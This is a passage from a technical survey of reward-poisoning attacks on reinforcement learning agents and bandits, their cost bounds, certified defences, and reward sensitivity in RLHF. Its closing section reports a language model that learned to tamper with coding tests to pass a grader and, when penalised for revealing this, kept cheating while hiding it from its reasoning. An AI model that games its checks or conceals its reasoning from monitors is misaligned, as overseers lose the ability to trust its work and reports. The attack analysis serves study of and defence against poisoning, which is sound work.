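In the loop, moving gives a reward of 0 and staying gives 1, whatever the transition probabilities. The target policy of always moving therefore receives nothing, while staying even once gives 1, so changing the transitions cannot make the target optimal. In the rare state, changing the transitions has no effect because the discount factor is 0 and the agent ignores what happens next. In the fork, the actions differ only in where they lead. If the attacker changes each relevant probability by 0.5, so that both actions lead to the left or right state with equal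 probability, each action has a value of 4.5.

The probability change of 0.5 can't be compared with the reward change of 0.45 in the same problem, because doubling all the rewards in the fork would double the reward change the attacker needs but leave the probability change the same.

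## Agents that are still learning

In the earlier sections, the agent usually plans from a finished reward table or data set. An agent that is still learning takes an action, receives a reward, adjusts its estimates and acts again, and an attacker can change each reward as it arrives.

The size of such an attack can mean the largest change to any single reward, which corresponds to ‖δ‖∞ for a table, or the total, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all T steps. An attack can be smaller by one measure and larger by the other. In the loop, raising the reward for moving and lowering the reward for staying by slightly more than 0.5 each makes moving optimal, but the attacker then changes the reward at every step, so the total after a million steps is about 500,000. The attacker could instead leave the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −0.1. The largest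 change is then 1.1, more than twice as large, but the attacker changes a reward only when the agent stays. If the agent stays a thousand times in a million steps, the total is 1,100.

### Limits on the change at each step

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied attacks on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry at each step. After taking a in s, receiving a reward r and arriving in s′, it replaces Q(s, a) with

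(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and δ is the attacker's change. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks one at random. The attacker knows the MDP, sees the agent's table, and can change each reward by at most b. An attack succeeds if the agent's table disagrees with the target policy at only a finite expected number of steps.

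The outcome depends on how b compares with four thresholds. In the table, g is the largest Q* gap between the best action and the target policy's action, over the states where the attacker cares what the agent does. The chain is Zhang and colleagues' example, which has five states in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1, and γ is 0.9. Under the optimal policy, the agent always goes right. The target policy differs only in the leftmost state, where the agent keeps walking into the wall.

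| Threshold | Value | What happens | Loop | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | ½(1 − γ) × smallest gap in any state | Below it, the agent learns the original optimal policy | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| b₂ | ½(1 − γ)g | Below it, the agent can't settle on the target | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| b₃ | ½(1 + γ)g | Above it, a fixed change for each action in each state is enough | 0.95 | 0.132 |
| b₄ | No formula | Above it, a faster attack that responds to the agent's table works in full | – | 1 |

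The values of b₁ and b₂ are the same as in the bounds for planners, but a learner needs a new proof because the attacker can vary the changes so that the agent's estimates never settle. The proof compares the agent with two imaginary learners that go through exactly the same states and actions. One always receives the original reward plus b, and the other always receives the original reward minus b. A higher reward or a higher next value never lowers an estimate, so the agent's estimates stay between those of the imaginary learners at every update. The imaginary learners' rewards are fixed, so their estimates converge to Q* + b/(1 − γ) and Q* − b/(1 − γ). In the long run, the attacker can therefore shift the difference between two of the agent's estimates by at most 2b/(1 − γ). This is too little to close the largest gap if b is below b₂, and too little to close any gap if b is below b₁.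 The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and to reduce its learning rate at a suitable pace.

The upper threshold b₃ is Ma and colleagues' upper bound for a planner at zero margin, with the gap taken over the states that matter to the attacker. Their method can shift each action value by b/(1 + γ) without changing any reward by more than b. The target's action then gains 2b/(1 + γ) over the other actions, which exceeds g exactly when b > b₃. The attacker presents the resulting rewards from the start, so the agent does ordinary Q-learning with a fixed reward table, and its estimates converge to values that favour the target in every state.

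This leaves a wide range between b₂ and b₃. If the attacker specifies one action for every state, and the learning rate shrinks as the proof requires, the threshold within that range is exactly the planner's minimum, even for attackers who vary their changes. Once an attack has succeeded for good, the target's action always has the highest value in each state of the agent's table. Each update is then linear in the table, so the long-run averages of the estimates and the changes satisfy the Bellman equation. The averaged changes are therefore a fixed perturbation, no larger than b, that makes the target optimal. So b can't be smaller than the planner's minimum, and any larger b is enough.

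That minimum is 0.5 in the loop. In the chain it is 0.103, because an agent that walks into the wall forever gets a return of −1, while one that goes right from the leftmost state gets 0.385. Closing the 1.385 difference takes a change of 0.103 in each of five rewards, one of which recurs at every step.

Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on the chain also worked with b = 0.1, and conclude that their thresholds aren't tight. The exact minimum confirms that b₃ isn't tight. But b = 0.1 is slightly below the minimum, and the runs lasted only 100,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the proofs don't cover. The runs therefore don't show that the agent would have kept to the target indefinitely.

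### Fixed and adaptive changes

A fixed reward change depends only on the current state, action and next state. An adaptive change can also depend on what the agent has learned so far, and can make the agent adopt the target policy much sooner.

With fixed reward changes, the attacker has to wait for the agent to try every action often enough, and the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the chain, the agent starts next to the goal, and both the original and the target policy send it right. It reaches the leftmost state only by making several random moves left. If it acts at random a tenth of the time, it goes left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95, so each extra state multiplies the expected wait by roughly 0.95/0.05 = 19.

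An adaptive attacker can temporarily reward the agent for heading towards a state it would rarely visit, change its policy there, and then move on to the next state. Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid worlds, the number of steps off target under this strategy grows only polynomially with the number of states, as long as episodes aren't too long and the attacker cares about few states, at most on the order of the logarithm of the total. The proof also requires the limit b to be above b₄, so that it never reduces the attacker's changes to the reward.

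In simulations of the chain, the agent's table disagreed with the target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps under fixed attacks with b = 0.2. The average was 30.4 steps under adaptive attacks with b = 1, and 13 when a second learning algorithm refined the adaptive attack. The higher limit doesn't explain most of the difference, because raising b helped fixed attacks only a little. At b = 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. With b = 2 and chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps off target grew roughly exponentially for fixed attacks and linearly for adaptive ones, which is better than the theory guarantees.

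These results count the steps on which the agent's table disagrees with the target, not the amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. The fixed attack behind b₃ also alters the rewards of the target's own actions, so the total change to the rewards keeps growing after the agent has adopted the target.

### Total cost in multi-armed bandits

The total is easiest to analyse in a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with no states. At each step the learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward whose mean depends only on the arm. Companies use bandit algorithms to choose which news articles and advertisements to show. The learner's regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the learner's own expected total reward. Good algorithms keep regret over T steps proportional to log T, which is about 14 for a million steps and 16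 for ten million.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, first consider an attacker who knows the mean rewards. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target arm's, or zero if it doesn't. Whenever the learner chooses arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by Δᵢ + m, where m is a margin. The target arm is now the best, and each choice of another arm adds at least m to the learner's regret. If regret grows as log T, the learner can choose other arms only about log T times, so the total cost is of order

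log T × Σ (Δᵢ + m),

where the sum runs over the other arms. The gaps determine the size of each change, and log T limits how often the attacker makes one.

Raising the target arm's reward would also make it the best arm, but the learner would then choose it almost every time, so the total perturbation would grow in proportion to T. Lowering the rewards of all other arms by the same amount A works only if A exceeds the largest gap. If one gap is much larger than the rest, this changes most rewards by more than necessary.

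An attacker who doesn't know the means can estimate them from the rewards the learner receives. Jun and colleagues analyse such an attack on UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and chooses the arm with the highest sum. The bonus encourages the learner to try arms it knows little about. After N choices of an arm, its bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), where σ measures the noise and t is the current step. If the attack keeps another arm's average at least m below the target's, the learner returns to that arm only while its bonus is at least m, so N is at most 9σ² log t / m². The precise bound adds 2.

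For two arms with a gap of 1, noise σ = 0.1 and margin m = 0.1, there is at least a 95% probability that, over ten million steps, the learner chooses the non-target arm at most 147 times and the total change to the rewards is at most about 188. In one of the simulations, the learner chose the target arm in all but two of ten million steps. Without the attack, it chose that arm 156 times.

If the attacker knows T in advance, it can reduce the total by using a larger margin. With m = 3σ√(log T), which is 1.2 in the example, the bound on the number of choices falls from 147 to 3, and the bound on the total falls from 188 to about 9. In general, the total with this margin is of order Kσ√(log T), plus a term for the gaps that doesn't grow with T.

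*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that an attacker can't do much better against UCB, because the total change to the rewards must be at least of order Δ + σ√(log T), where Δ is the gap between two arms. To stop the learner from returning to an arm it has chosen N times, the attacker must lower that arm's average reward by Δ plus an amount comparable to UCB's exploration bonus. Multiplying by N gives a total of order NΔ + σ√(N log T), which is smallest when N = 1.

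These small totals depend on the learner's algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) considers an attacker who must succeed against every learner whose regret over T steps grows no faster than T^α. Against at least one of these learners, the total perturbation must grow at least as fast as T^α. For α = ½ and a million steps, T^α is 1,000, so the total must be at least 1,000, up to a constant factor.

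An attacker who only wants to cause losses can succeed against any algorithm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that, in a K-armed bandit, changing the rewards by a total of C is enough to cause regret of order KC if the learner runs for more than KC steps.

### Total cost when actions affect future states

In an MDP, the attacker can use the same approach, changing a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues give the agent rewards, and optionally transitions, from a changed MDP in which the target policy has the highest normalised return by a margin of ε. They leave the rewards and transitions for the target policy's actions unchanged.

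They measure success by the average mismatch, the share of the first T steps on which the agent takes an action other than the target's. For an agent that maximises average reward, the expected mismatch is at most

d_max × (regret + 2v) / (εT).

Here d_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour of the target spends in the state where the two policies differ, v is the largest absolute value of any state under the target, and regret is the agent's expected regret in the changed MDP. The bound follows from the conversion between return margins and action-value margins. Each time the agent departs from the target, its action has a value at least ε/d_max lower than that of the target's action. These losses add up to at most the regret plus 2v, where the 2v accounts for the states in which the agent starts and ends.

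The average reward change per step is at most the largest change in the table times this bound. Suppose the regret is 1,000 after a million steps, d_max is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Ignoring v, the agent departs from the target at most 5,000 times, or 0.5% of the time. If no reward changes by more than 2, the changes total at most 10,000, an average of 0.01 per step. If regret grows as √T, the average falls to 0.001 after a hundred million steps.

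As in linear MDPs, a larger margin ε leads to fewer departures but requires larger reward changes. The choice of ε therefore matters even to an attacker who would accept any positive margin.

For agents with a discount factor below 1, Rakhsha and colleagues don't measure regret. They count the steps on which the agent takes an action that no policy within ε of the best would take. In the changed MDP, only the target policy is within ε of the best, so this count equals the number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy.

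The simulations used the four-state chain described earlier and a nine-state navigation task, and the attacker could change both rewards and transitions. Against a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, the average mismatch with the target policy and the average size of the changes kept falling. Against Q-learning with a constant rate of random exploration, both levelled off because the agent kept departing from the target. When the attack also altered the rewards and transitions of the target policy's own actions, the total change grew in proportion to T. Yet against a planner, where size was measured by the largest change in the table, this attack was the smaller of the two.

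### Rewards that must stay within a range

All these attacks assume that the attacker can lower a reward as far as necessary. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study the case where every reward must stay between 0 and 1, as it might if rewards are ratings on a fixed scale. The agents they study learn over T episodes of H steps each, with regret that grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

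If rewards have no such limits, reward changes alone are enough, even for an attacker who doesn't know the MDP at first. The attacker lowers the reward for each departure from the target policy by enough to outweigh any gain it could bring in the rest of the episode. The total reward change grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Not knowing the MDP at first adds little to this total. The attacker estimates only the mean rewards and makes up for not knowing the transitions by lowering rewards more than would otherwise be necessary.

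With bounded rewards, this can fail. The counterexample has the same states and actions as the loop but different rewards, and each episode lasts two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving earns 1 in either state. The target is to stay in both. An agent that starts in A and follows the target earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker cannot set the reward for moving below 0, so an agent that moves to B and then stays there earns at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. Without that limit, the attacker could make the target optimal by setting the reward for moving below −0.1.

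Rangi and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. Without this condition, limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 doesn't rule out any target, because the attacker can set the reward to 1 for every target action and to 0 for every other action. In the example, the attacker can succeed by lowering the reward to just below 0.5 for staying in B and to 0 for moving. But if some episodes start in B, an agent that follows the target will keep receiving altered rewards there, and the total will grow in proportion to T. The bounds on rewards can still rule out a successful attack whose total grows slowly.

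An attacker who can change only the agent's actions, before they take effect, isn't guaranteed to succeed either. In the example, replacing "move" with "stay" in A makes the two choices equally good, but can't make staying strictly better. An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can always succeed if every target action has a positive mean reward. The total reward change and the number of replaced actions then each grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds on both are inversely proportional to the smallest mean reward of any target action. The attacker can't push another action's reward below 0, so a target action with a small mean reward can beat the alternatives by only a small margin.

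To work against every learner of this kind, an attack must change rewards and transitions by a total, C, that grows at least as fast as √T. Rangi and colleagues infer this from an existing robust algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and so does the regret. The agent's average reward then still approaches that of the original optimal policy, so the agent can't be following a worse target policy most of the time.

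Bounded rewards are less of an obstacle in bandits, where choosing another arm can't lead to a better state. Lowering every other arm's reward to 0 makes any target arm with a positive mean the best. The total perturbation can still grow quickly if the target arm's mean is close to 0, because the attacker then has little room to make other arms look worse. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on this total for bounded rewards when the attacker alters a UCB learner's initial data.

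## What the bounds offer a defender

A lower bound on the size of a successful attack also gives the designer a guarantee. If a policy becomes optimal only when some reward changes by at least 0.45, an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.3 cannot make that policy optimal.

### Ruling out targets with a cap on tampering

Suppose an attacker can change each reward by at most b. By the lemma behind the gap bounds, the difference between two optimal action values then shifts by at most 2b/(1 − γ). An action whose value is below the best in its state by more than this can't become optimal, so the attacker can't force a policy that uses it. To identify such actions, the defender has to know b, the original rewards and the transitions.

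With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a perturbation can overcome a gap of at most 6. In the fork, going right trails by 9, so it cannot become optimal. In the loop, moving trails by only 1, so the gap doesn't rule it out. But the policy of always moving still cannot become optimal, because the return bound requires a perturbation of at least 0.5.

In practice the designer often has only estimates. Suppose that each estimated reward may be wrong by e, and that the estimated transitions may send a share p of the probability to the wrong next states. Let V be the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. The estimated action values are then wrong by at most (e + γpV)/(1 − γ), and the lower bound on the attack falls to

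½(1 − γ)Δ − e − γpV.

In the fork, the best state has value 10 and the worst has value 0, so the last term is 9p. With exact rewards, the bound stays above the cap of 0.3 only if p is below 1.7%. If the rewards may also be wrong by 0.1, p must be below 0.6%. Transition errors don't matter when the agent plans with the same estimated model as the designer, because the attacker then has to change that model's optimal policy.

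A designer can also use the gaps to detect tampering. If an agent that optimises correctly goes right in the fork, some reward has changed by at least 0.45, or the designer's estimates are wrong. This check needs gaps from the original rewards. A designer who sees only the delivered table still knows that the original best action trails the table's best action by no more than 6, but an attacker can make this test inconclusive. Changing all four of the fork's rewards by 0.3 can leave going left only 3 ahead, and the designer can then no longer rule out that going right was originally best.

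For agents that are still learning, Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "certified to be safe" when the perturbation is below their lower threshold, which uses the same gap. A designer who can limit the attacker's total perturbation over a long run, but not the size of each change, needs the convex program from *When Can You Poison Rewards?* instead.

### The ties that a cheap attack leaves behind

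Without a cap on the size of the change, the original rewards could be anything. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) replaces the cap with the assumption that the attacker makes the smallest Euclidean change to the rewards that lets the target policy beat every other deterministic policy by a return margin ε. The agent knows the transitions but sees only the changed rewards. It can identify the target policy because that policy is optimal for those rewards. The paper also assumes that every policy visits every state.

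The simplest example is a single state with seven actions. The best two actions have rewards of 10 and 9, and the target action has a reward of 3. If the target must beat every other action by at least 1, the smallest attack raises its reward to 8 and lowers the best two to 7. This just meets the required margin, and lowering those two further would make the attack larger than necessary. The other four actions are already far enough behind, so the attacker leaves them unchanged.

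In a larger MDP, the ties are between neighbour policies. Any neighbour that the attack had to push down ends up exactly ε below the target in normalised return. As with a single rival, the cheapest change is proportional to the difference in occupancy, so the agent can write the original rewards as

R = R′ + Σ α(s, a) [d_{s,a} − d†],

where R′ is the table it sees, d_{s,a} is the occupancy of the neighbour that takes a in s, and the sum covers only the neighbours that trail by exactly ε. The numbers α(s, a) are unknown but never negative. In the seven-action example they are 3 and 2. The attack took 3 from one action and 2 from the other, and gave the total of 5 to the target action.

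### Choosing a policy for the worst case

The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case true return over all the original rewards that could have led to the table it sees. In the seven-action example, if the agent takes each tied action at least as often as the target action, undoing any transfer of reward from a tied action to the target action can't lower its expected reward. If it took the target action more often than one of the tied actions, a large enough α would make its true return arbitrarily low.

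Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent picks the one that earns the most on average under the changed rewards. Here it takes all three actions equally often and earns an average of 22/3 ≈ 7.33 under both the changed and the original rewards. Under the original rewards, the target action would have earned 3 and the best action 10.

The general version is a linear program. It maximises the return under R′, subject to

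Σ [d_{s,a}(s′, a′) − d†(s′, a′)] d(s′, a′) ≥ 0

for every tied neighbour, where d is the occupancy of the agent's own policy. The worst case is then that nobody changed the rewards at all. The policy's true return is therefore at least the return that the agent can calculate from the table it has, and no policy has a better worst case.

We can apply this to the loop after Ma and colleagues' attack, which swaps the rewards for moving and staying. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. Both neighbouring policies score below the target policy by the same amount, and the program's solution is to stay half the time and move half the time. The true normalised return of this solution is 0.5, halfway between the target policy's 0 and the original optimum's 1.

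A bound in the 2021 preprint of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* accounts for that halfway result. It compares the defended agent's shortfall from the original optimum with that of the target policy. If actions don't affect the next state, the defence roughly halves the shortfall, apart from terms that depend on the margin and on how much worse the defence performs under the changed rewards. The guarantee weakens as actions influence later states more strongly. If undoing part of the attack would raise the target policy's return more than the defence's, the defence can be worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount for some original rewards. The lower bound on the defence's true return still holds, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over having no defence.

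### When the margin is unknown

An agent that doesn't know ε can use an upper limit on it, ε_D. The agent measures how far the closest neighbour trails the target in the changed table. If an attack took place and ε_D is high enough, this distance is exactly ε, because the attack leaves at least one neighbour trailing by ε and none by less. The agent then adopts the same policy it would have adopted if it had known ε.

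If the limit is too low, the agent concludes that no attack took place and adopts the target policy. If it is high and the rewards are genuine, the agent may mistake an ordinary runner-up for an action whose reward was tampered with. Suppose the seven actions have their original rewards, the apparent target is the action worth 10, and ε_D is 2. The action worth 9 trails by only 1, so the agent chooses between the two at random and loses 0.5 on average. The agent can't tell from the changed table alone which mistake is the greater danger, because every table has a closest neighbour.

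The agent also has to know how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the attacker minimises the summed change, the defence has a similar guarantee and an efficient solution. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, no policy has a guarantee for some tables, because the attacker can make extra changes that don't increase the largest one but destroy the information the agent needs. If the agent knows only that the attacker minimises some p-norm with p finite, it can avoid the target's action in every state. The true return of such a policy is never below its apparent return, but computing the best possible guarantee in this case is NP-hard.

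### Results in simulation

The experiments include Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain, here with γ = 0.99, an attack margin of 0.1 and ε_D = 0.2. The original optimal policy has a normalised return of 0.34, and the target policy has a return of −0.42. The defended agent follows the target policy except in the third state, where it goes left 94% of the time. Its return is 0.03, so it recovers about three-fifths of the loss. To two decimals, this return equals the one the agent could calculate from the changed rewards.

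In the nine-state navigation task and a modified version of Ma and colleagues' first grid world, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever ε_D was at least as large as the true margin. Solving the defence problem for a 100-state chain took less than two seconds on a laptop.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic also added random noise to the rewards, either before or after the attack. The defence still did better than the target policy on average, but noise added after the attack hurt the defence more because it broke the exact ties. By default, the program counts a neighbour as tied if its distance from the target is within 0.0001 of the margin. Widening this tolerance to 0.1 helped when the rewards were noisy. When they weren't, it could lower the return because the program treated untouched neighbours as tied.

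### An attacker who pays more than necessary

An attacker can break the pattern on purpose, which is a harder test than random noise. Suppose one of the seven actions has a true reward of 0. The attacker raises the target action's reward to 8 and this action's reward to 7, and lowers the rest to at most 6. The agent sees a single tie and divides its choices between the two actions. It expects 7.5 but earns 1.5, half of what it would have earned with no defence. The attack has a Euclidean size of at least 9.9, compared with 6.2 for the smallest attack.

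Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic answer that every guarantee needs some restriction on the attacker. They prove that no policy has any guarantee if the agent can't rule out an attacker who is indifferent to the size of the reward change. Earlier work limits the attacker's budget or the number of episodes it can corrupt, while they assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that achieves its goal, which they consider natural for a strategic opponent. But their proof doesn't make this assumption safe to rely on, because an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to exceed the minimum. An error in a cap on budget or episodes is also easier to guard against, since a designer can set the cap generously, while a small deliberate departure from the minimum can hide a tie.

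They acknowledge a related weakness: an attacker can defeat the defence by choosing a margin above ε_D, though a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards. They leave the resulting game to later work. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, by Nika, Singla and Radanovic, studies such a game over T rounds. The defender learns from experience which parameter to use, and its total shortfall compared with the best parameter in hindsight grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. This guarantee is relative to the best parameter, so it is of little help if every parameter does badly.

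### Counting altered trajectories

Certified defences for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a fixed data set, make no assumption about what the attacker wants. Their guarantees hold when the attacker alters up to a set number of trajectories, or recorded episodes, by any amount. The gap bounds instead cover changes of limited size to any number of trajectories. An attacker who shifts every reward by 0.01 alters every trajectory, so the certificate does not apply, but a modest gap is enough to stop the attack. One forged trajectory with an enormous reward can defeat the gap bound, but a certificate still covers it.

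*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the data into parts, such as 50, and trains a separate policy on each. In each state, the agent takes the action that wins the most votes. A trajectory's own content determines which part it belongs to, so adding or removing one trajectory affects one vote, and replacing one counts as two changes. K changes can therefore alter at most K votes. Moving a vote from the leading action to a rival cuts the lead by two, so the chosen action is safe if its lead exceeds 2K. If 40 policies vote for one action and 10 for another, the lead is 30, and the choice is safe against any 14 changes.

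The vote lead plays the same role here as the action-value gap in the earlier bounds. With 50 parts, no action can lead by more than 50 votes, so the certified size can't exceed about 25 trajectories, however large the data set. In Freeway, a video game where the agent crosses a busy road, the largest certified size is only 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories. For policies trained with DQN, a standard deep-learning form of Q-learning, the certified size averaged over all steps was 16.8 in Freeway, 7.2 in a motorway-driving task and 2.1 in Breakout, where the agent returns a ball with a paddle.

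Protection lowered the average score in Freeway from 12.0 to 11.0 and in Breakout from 97.6 to 60.3, though the Breakout scores varied widely between runs. It did not measurably reduce performance in the driving task. A variant that also counts votes from recent states took 79 seconds to play a Freeway episode, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

Wu and colleagues certify a return by finding every action that K changed votes could produce, following all the resulting trajectories and taking the lowest total reward. The method requires a deterministic environment, and the number of trajectories grows so fast that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

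*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by using differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no small part of the data can affect the outcome much. For example, if altering r trajectories can at most double the probability of any training outcome, and returns are never negative, then the expected return after tampering is at least half of what it would be without tampering. The full bounds add corrections for less strict forms of privacy, and they hold with a stated probability because they rely on sampled returns. They also cover random environments and continuous actions.

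The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for DQN. "Certified size" is the average number of trajectories that can be altered without changing the agent's action.

| Training | Freeway score | Freeway certified size | Breakout score | Breakout certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | none | 385.4 | none |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
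| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At a similar score, the noisy training certifies almost six times as many trajectories as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. More noise raises the certified size further, but in Breakout the highest noise level lowers the score by 30%.

Liu and colleagues' main comparison, with COPA, shows a larger gap. They guarantee that performance falls by no more than half when an attacker alters 7.17% of the Freeway trajectories, and they give 0.008% as the corresponding figure for COPA. These percentages seem to refer to data sets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues had 976 Freeway trajectories, and 0.008% of those would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. Wu and colleagues had 121,892, and 0.008% of those is about 10, compared with about 70 for the newer method. If the percentages do refer to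 different data sets, the Breakout figures of 2.05% and 0.0075% correspond to about 75 and 16 trajectories. The newer method then tolerates about seven times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway and five times as many in Breakout, although the ratios of the percentages are in the hundreds. The guarantees also differ, because COPA certifies the return of particular trajectories and Liu and colleagues certify an average.

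Neither certificate covers tampering after training. For falsified observations, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) provides lower bounds on a risk-adjusted measure of reward, and describes an earlier certificate based on the margin between the two highest Q-values. Some models keep learning after training from rewards in their input, and *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a training method to make that learning resistant to corrupted rewards. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most certificates assume the attacker alters a fraction of the data before training begins, whereas an attacker who supplies feedback during training can watch the learner and choose each alteration accordingly.

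## Rewards learned for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, such as the version they started from. With this penalty, even a tiny change in reward can shift the optimal policy slightly, so a perturbation doesn't have to reach a minimum size to change it.

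### The optimal policy under a penalty

Treat a whole answer as one action, so each prompt is a single decision. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the probability that the model gives it, and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The language model maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. The sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is

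π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, at π = π*.

Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

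π*(y)/π*(z) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] × exp([r(y) − r(z)]/β).

Raising y's reward by δ relative to z's therefore multiplies the odds of y against z by exp(δ/β). If these odds are 1:99, making them even requires exp(δ/β) = 99, so δ = β log 99 ≈ 4.6β. That is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01. An attacker can raise y's reward by δ/2 and lower z's by the same amount, so neither reward has to change by more than 0.23 at β = 0.1 or 0.023 at β = 0.01.

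The threshold reappears as β goes to zero. Suppose the reference model gives y and z equal probability, and z's reward is 1 higher than y's. The table shows how often the optimal policy chooses y over z after y's reward rises by δ relative to z's.

| δ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |

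As β shrinks, the policy switches from z to y over an ever narrower range around δ = 1, the original gap. If the reference model favours z by 99 to 1, z and y are equally likely when δ = 1 + 4.6β, which also approaches 1. But the safe radius is still zero for any positive β.

### The Policy Cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies when a small change in reward produces a large change in the optimal policy. It models text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Without regularisation, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward wherever every state has a single best action under that reward and all nearby ones. With a finite vocabulary, a deterministic policy can't change by a small amount, so continuity means that the optimal policy stays the same for all rewards within some distance of the original. The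 theorem doesn't give this distance, the safe radius.

The optimal policy can change abruptly where two actions tie for the highest value. To prove this, Xu raises the action value of one tied action by ε and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the corresponding rewards, much as Ma and colleagues did to show that any target policy is achievable. No reward changes by more than (1 + γ)ε, but the raised action is now the only optimal one. If the agent had chosen uniformly at random among ten tied actions, nine-tenths of its probability moves to the raised action, however small ε is.

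Xu argues that ties are common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, since many different texts then earn the same reward. Users may still care how these texts differ in reasoning, format or length, and a small extra reward can break the tie. One of his examples is a training method that subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer misses a requested length. However, an answer that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, and a correct answer earns only 1, so this penalty can do more than break ties.

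Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions, removes the jumps. If the bonus has weight α and no reward changes by more than x, Xu proves that the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

x / (2α(1 − γ)).

As in the earlier lemma, the action values change by at most x/(1 − γ). Dividing by 2α gives a bound on the change in probabilities. The bound also holds for a KL penalty applied at each token, with β in place of α, because such a penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term β log π_ref added to each reward, and the perturbation does not change this term.

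With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a penalty weight α = 0.1, a reward change of 0.001 moves at most 5% of the policy's probability. With α = 0.001 the bound is 500%, which rules nothing out because no more than 100% can move. Regularisation thus makes the policy change gradually instead of abruptly as the reward changes, but under a weak penalty the change can be so rapid that the difference hardly matters in practice. A strong penalty makes the policy more stable but also makes it choose lower-reward actions more often.

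Xu's evidence about real language models is weaker than his theorems and comes mostly from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with coding tests when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. After the researchers added a penalty for reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model still cheated, but its reasoning rarely revealed this. Xu acknowledges that the size of this reward change is unknown. In another experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met every user constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. One would expect both results from a reward that omits something important, even without a discontinuity.

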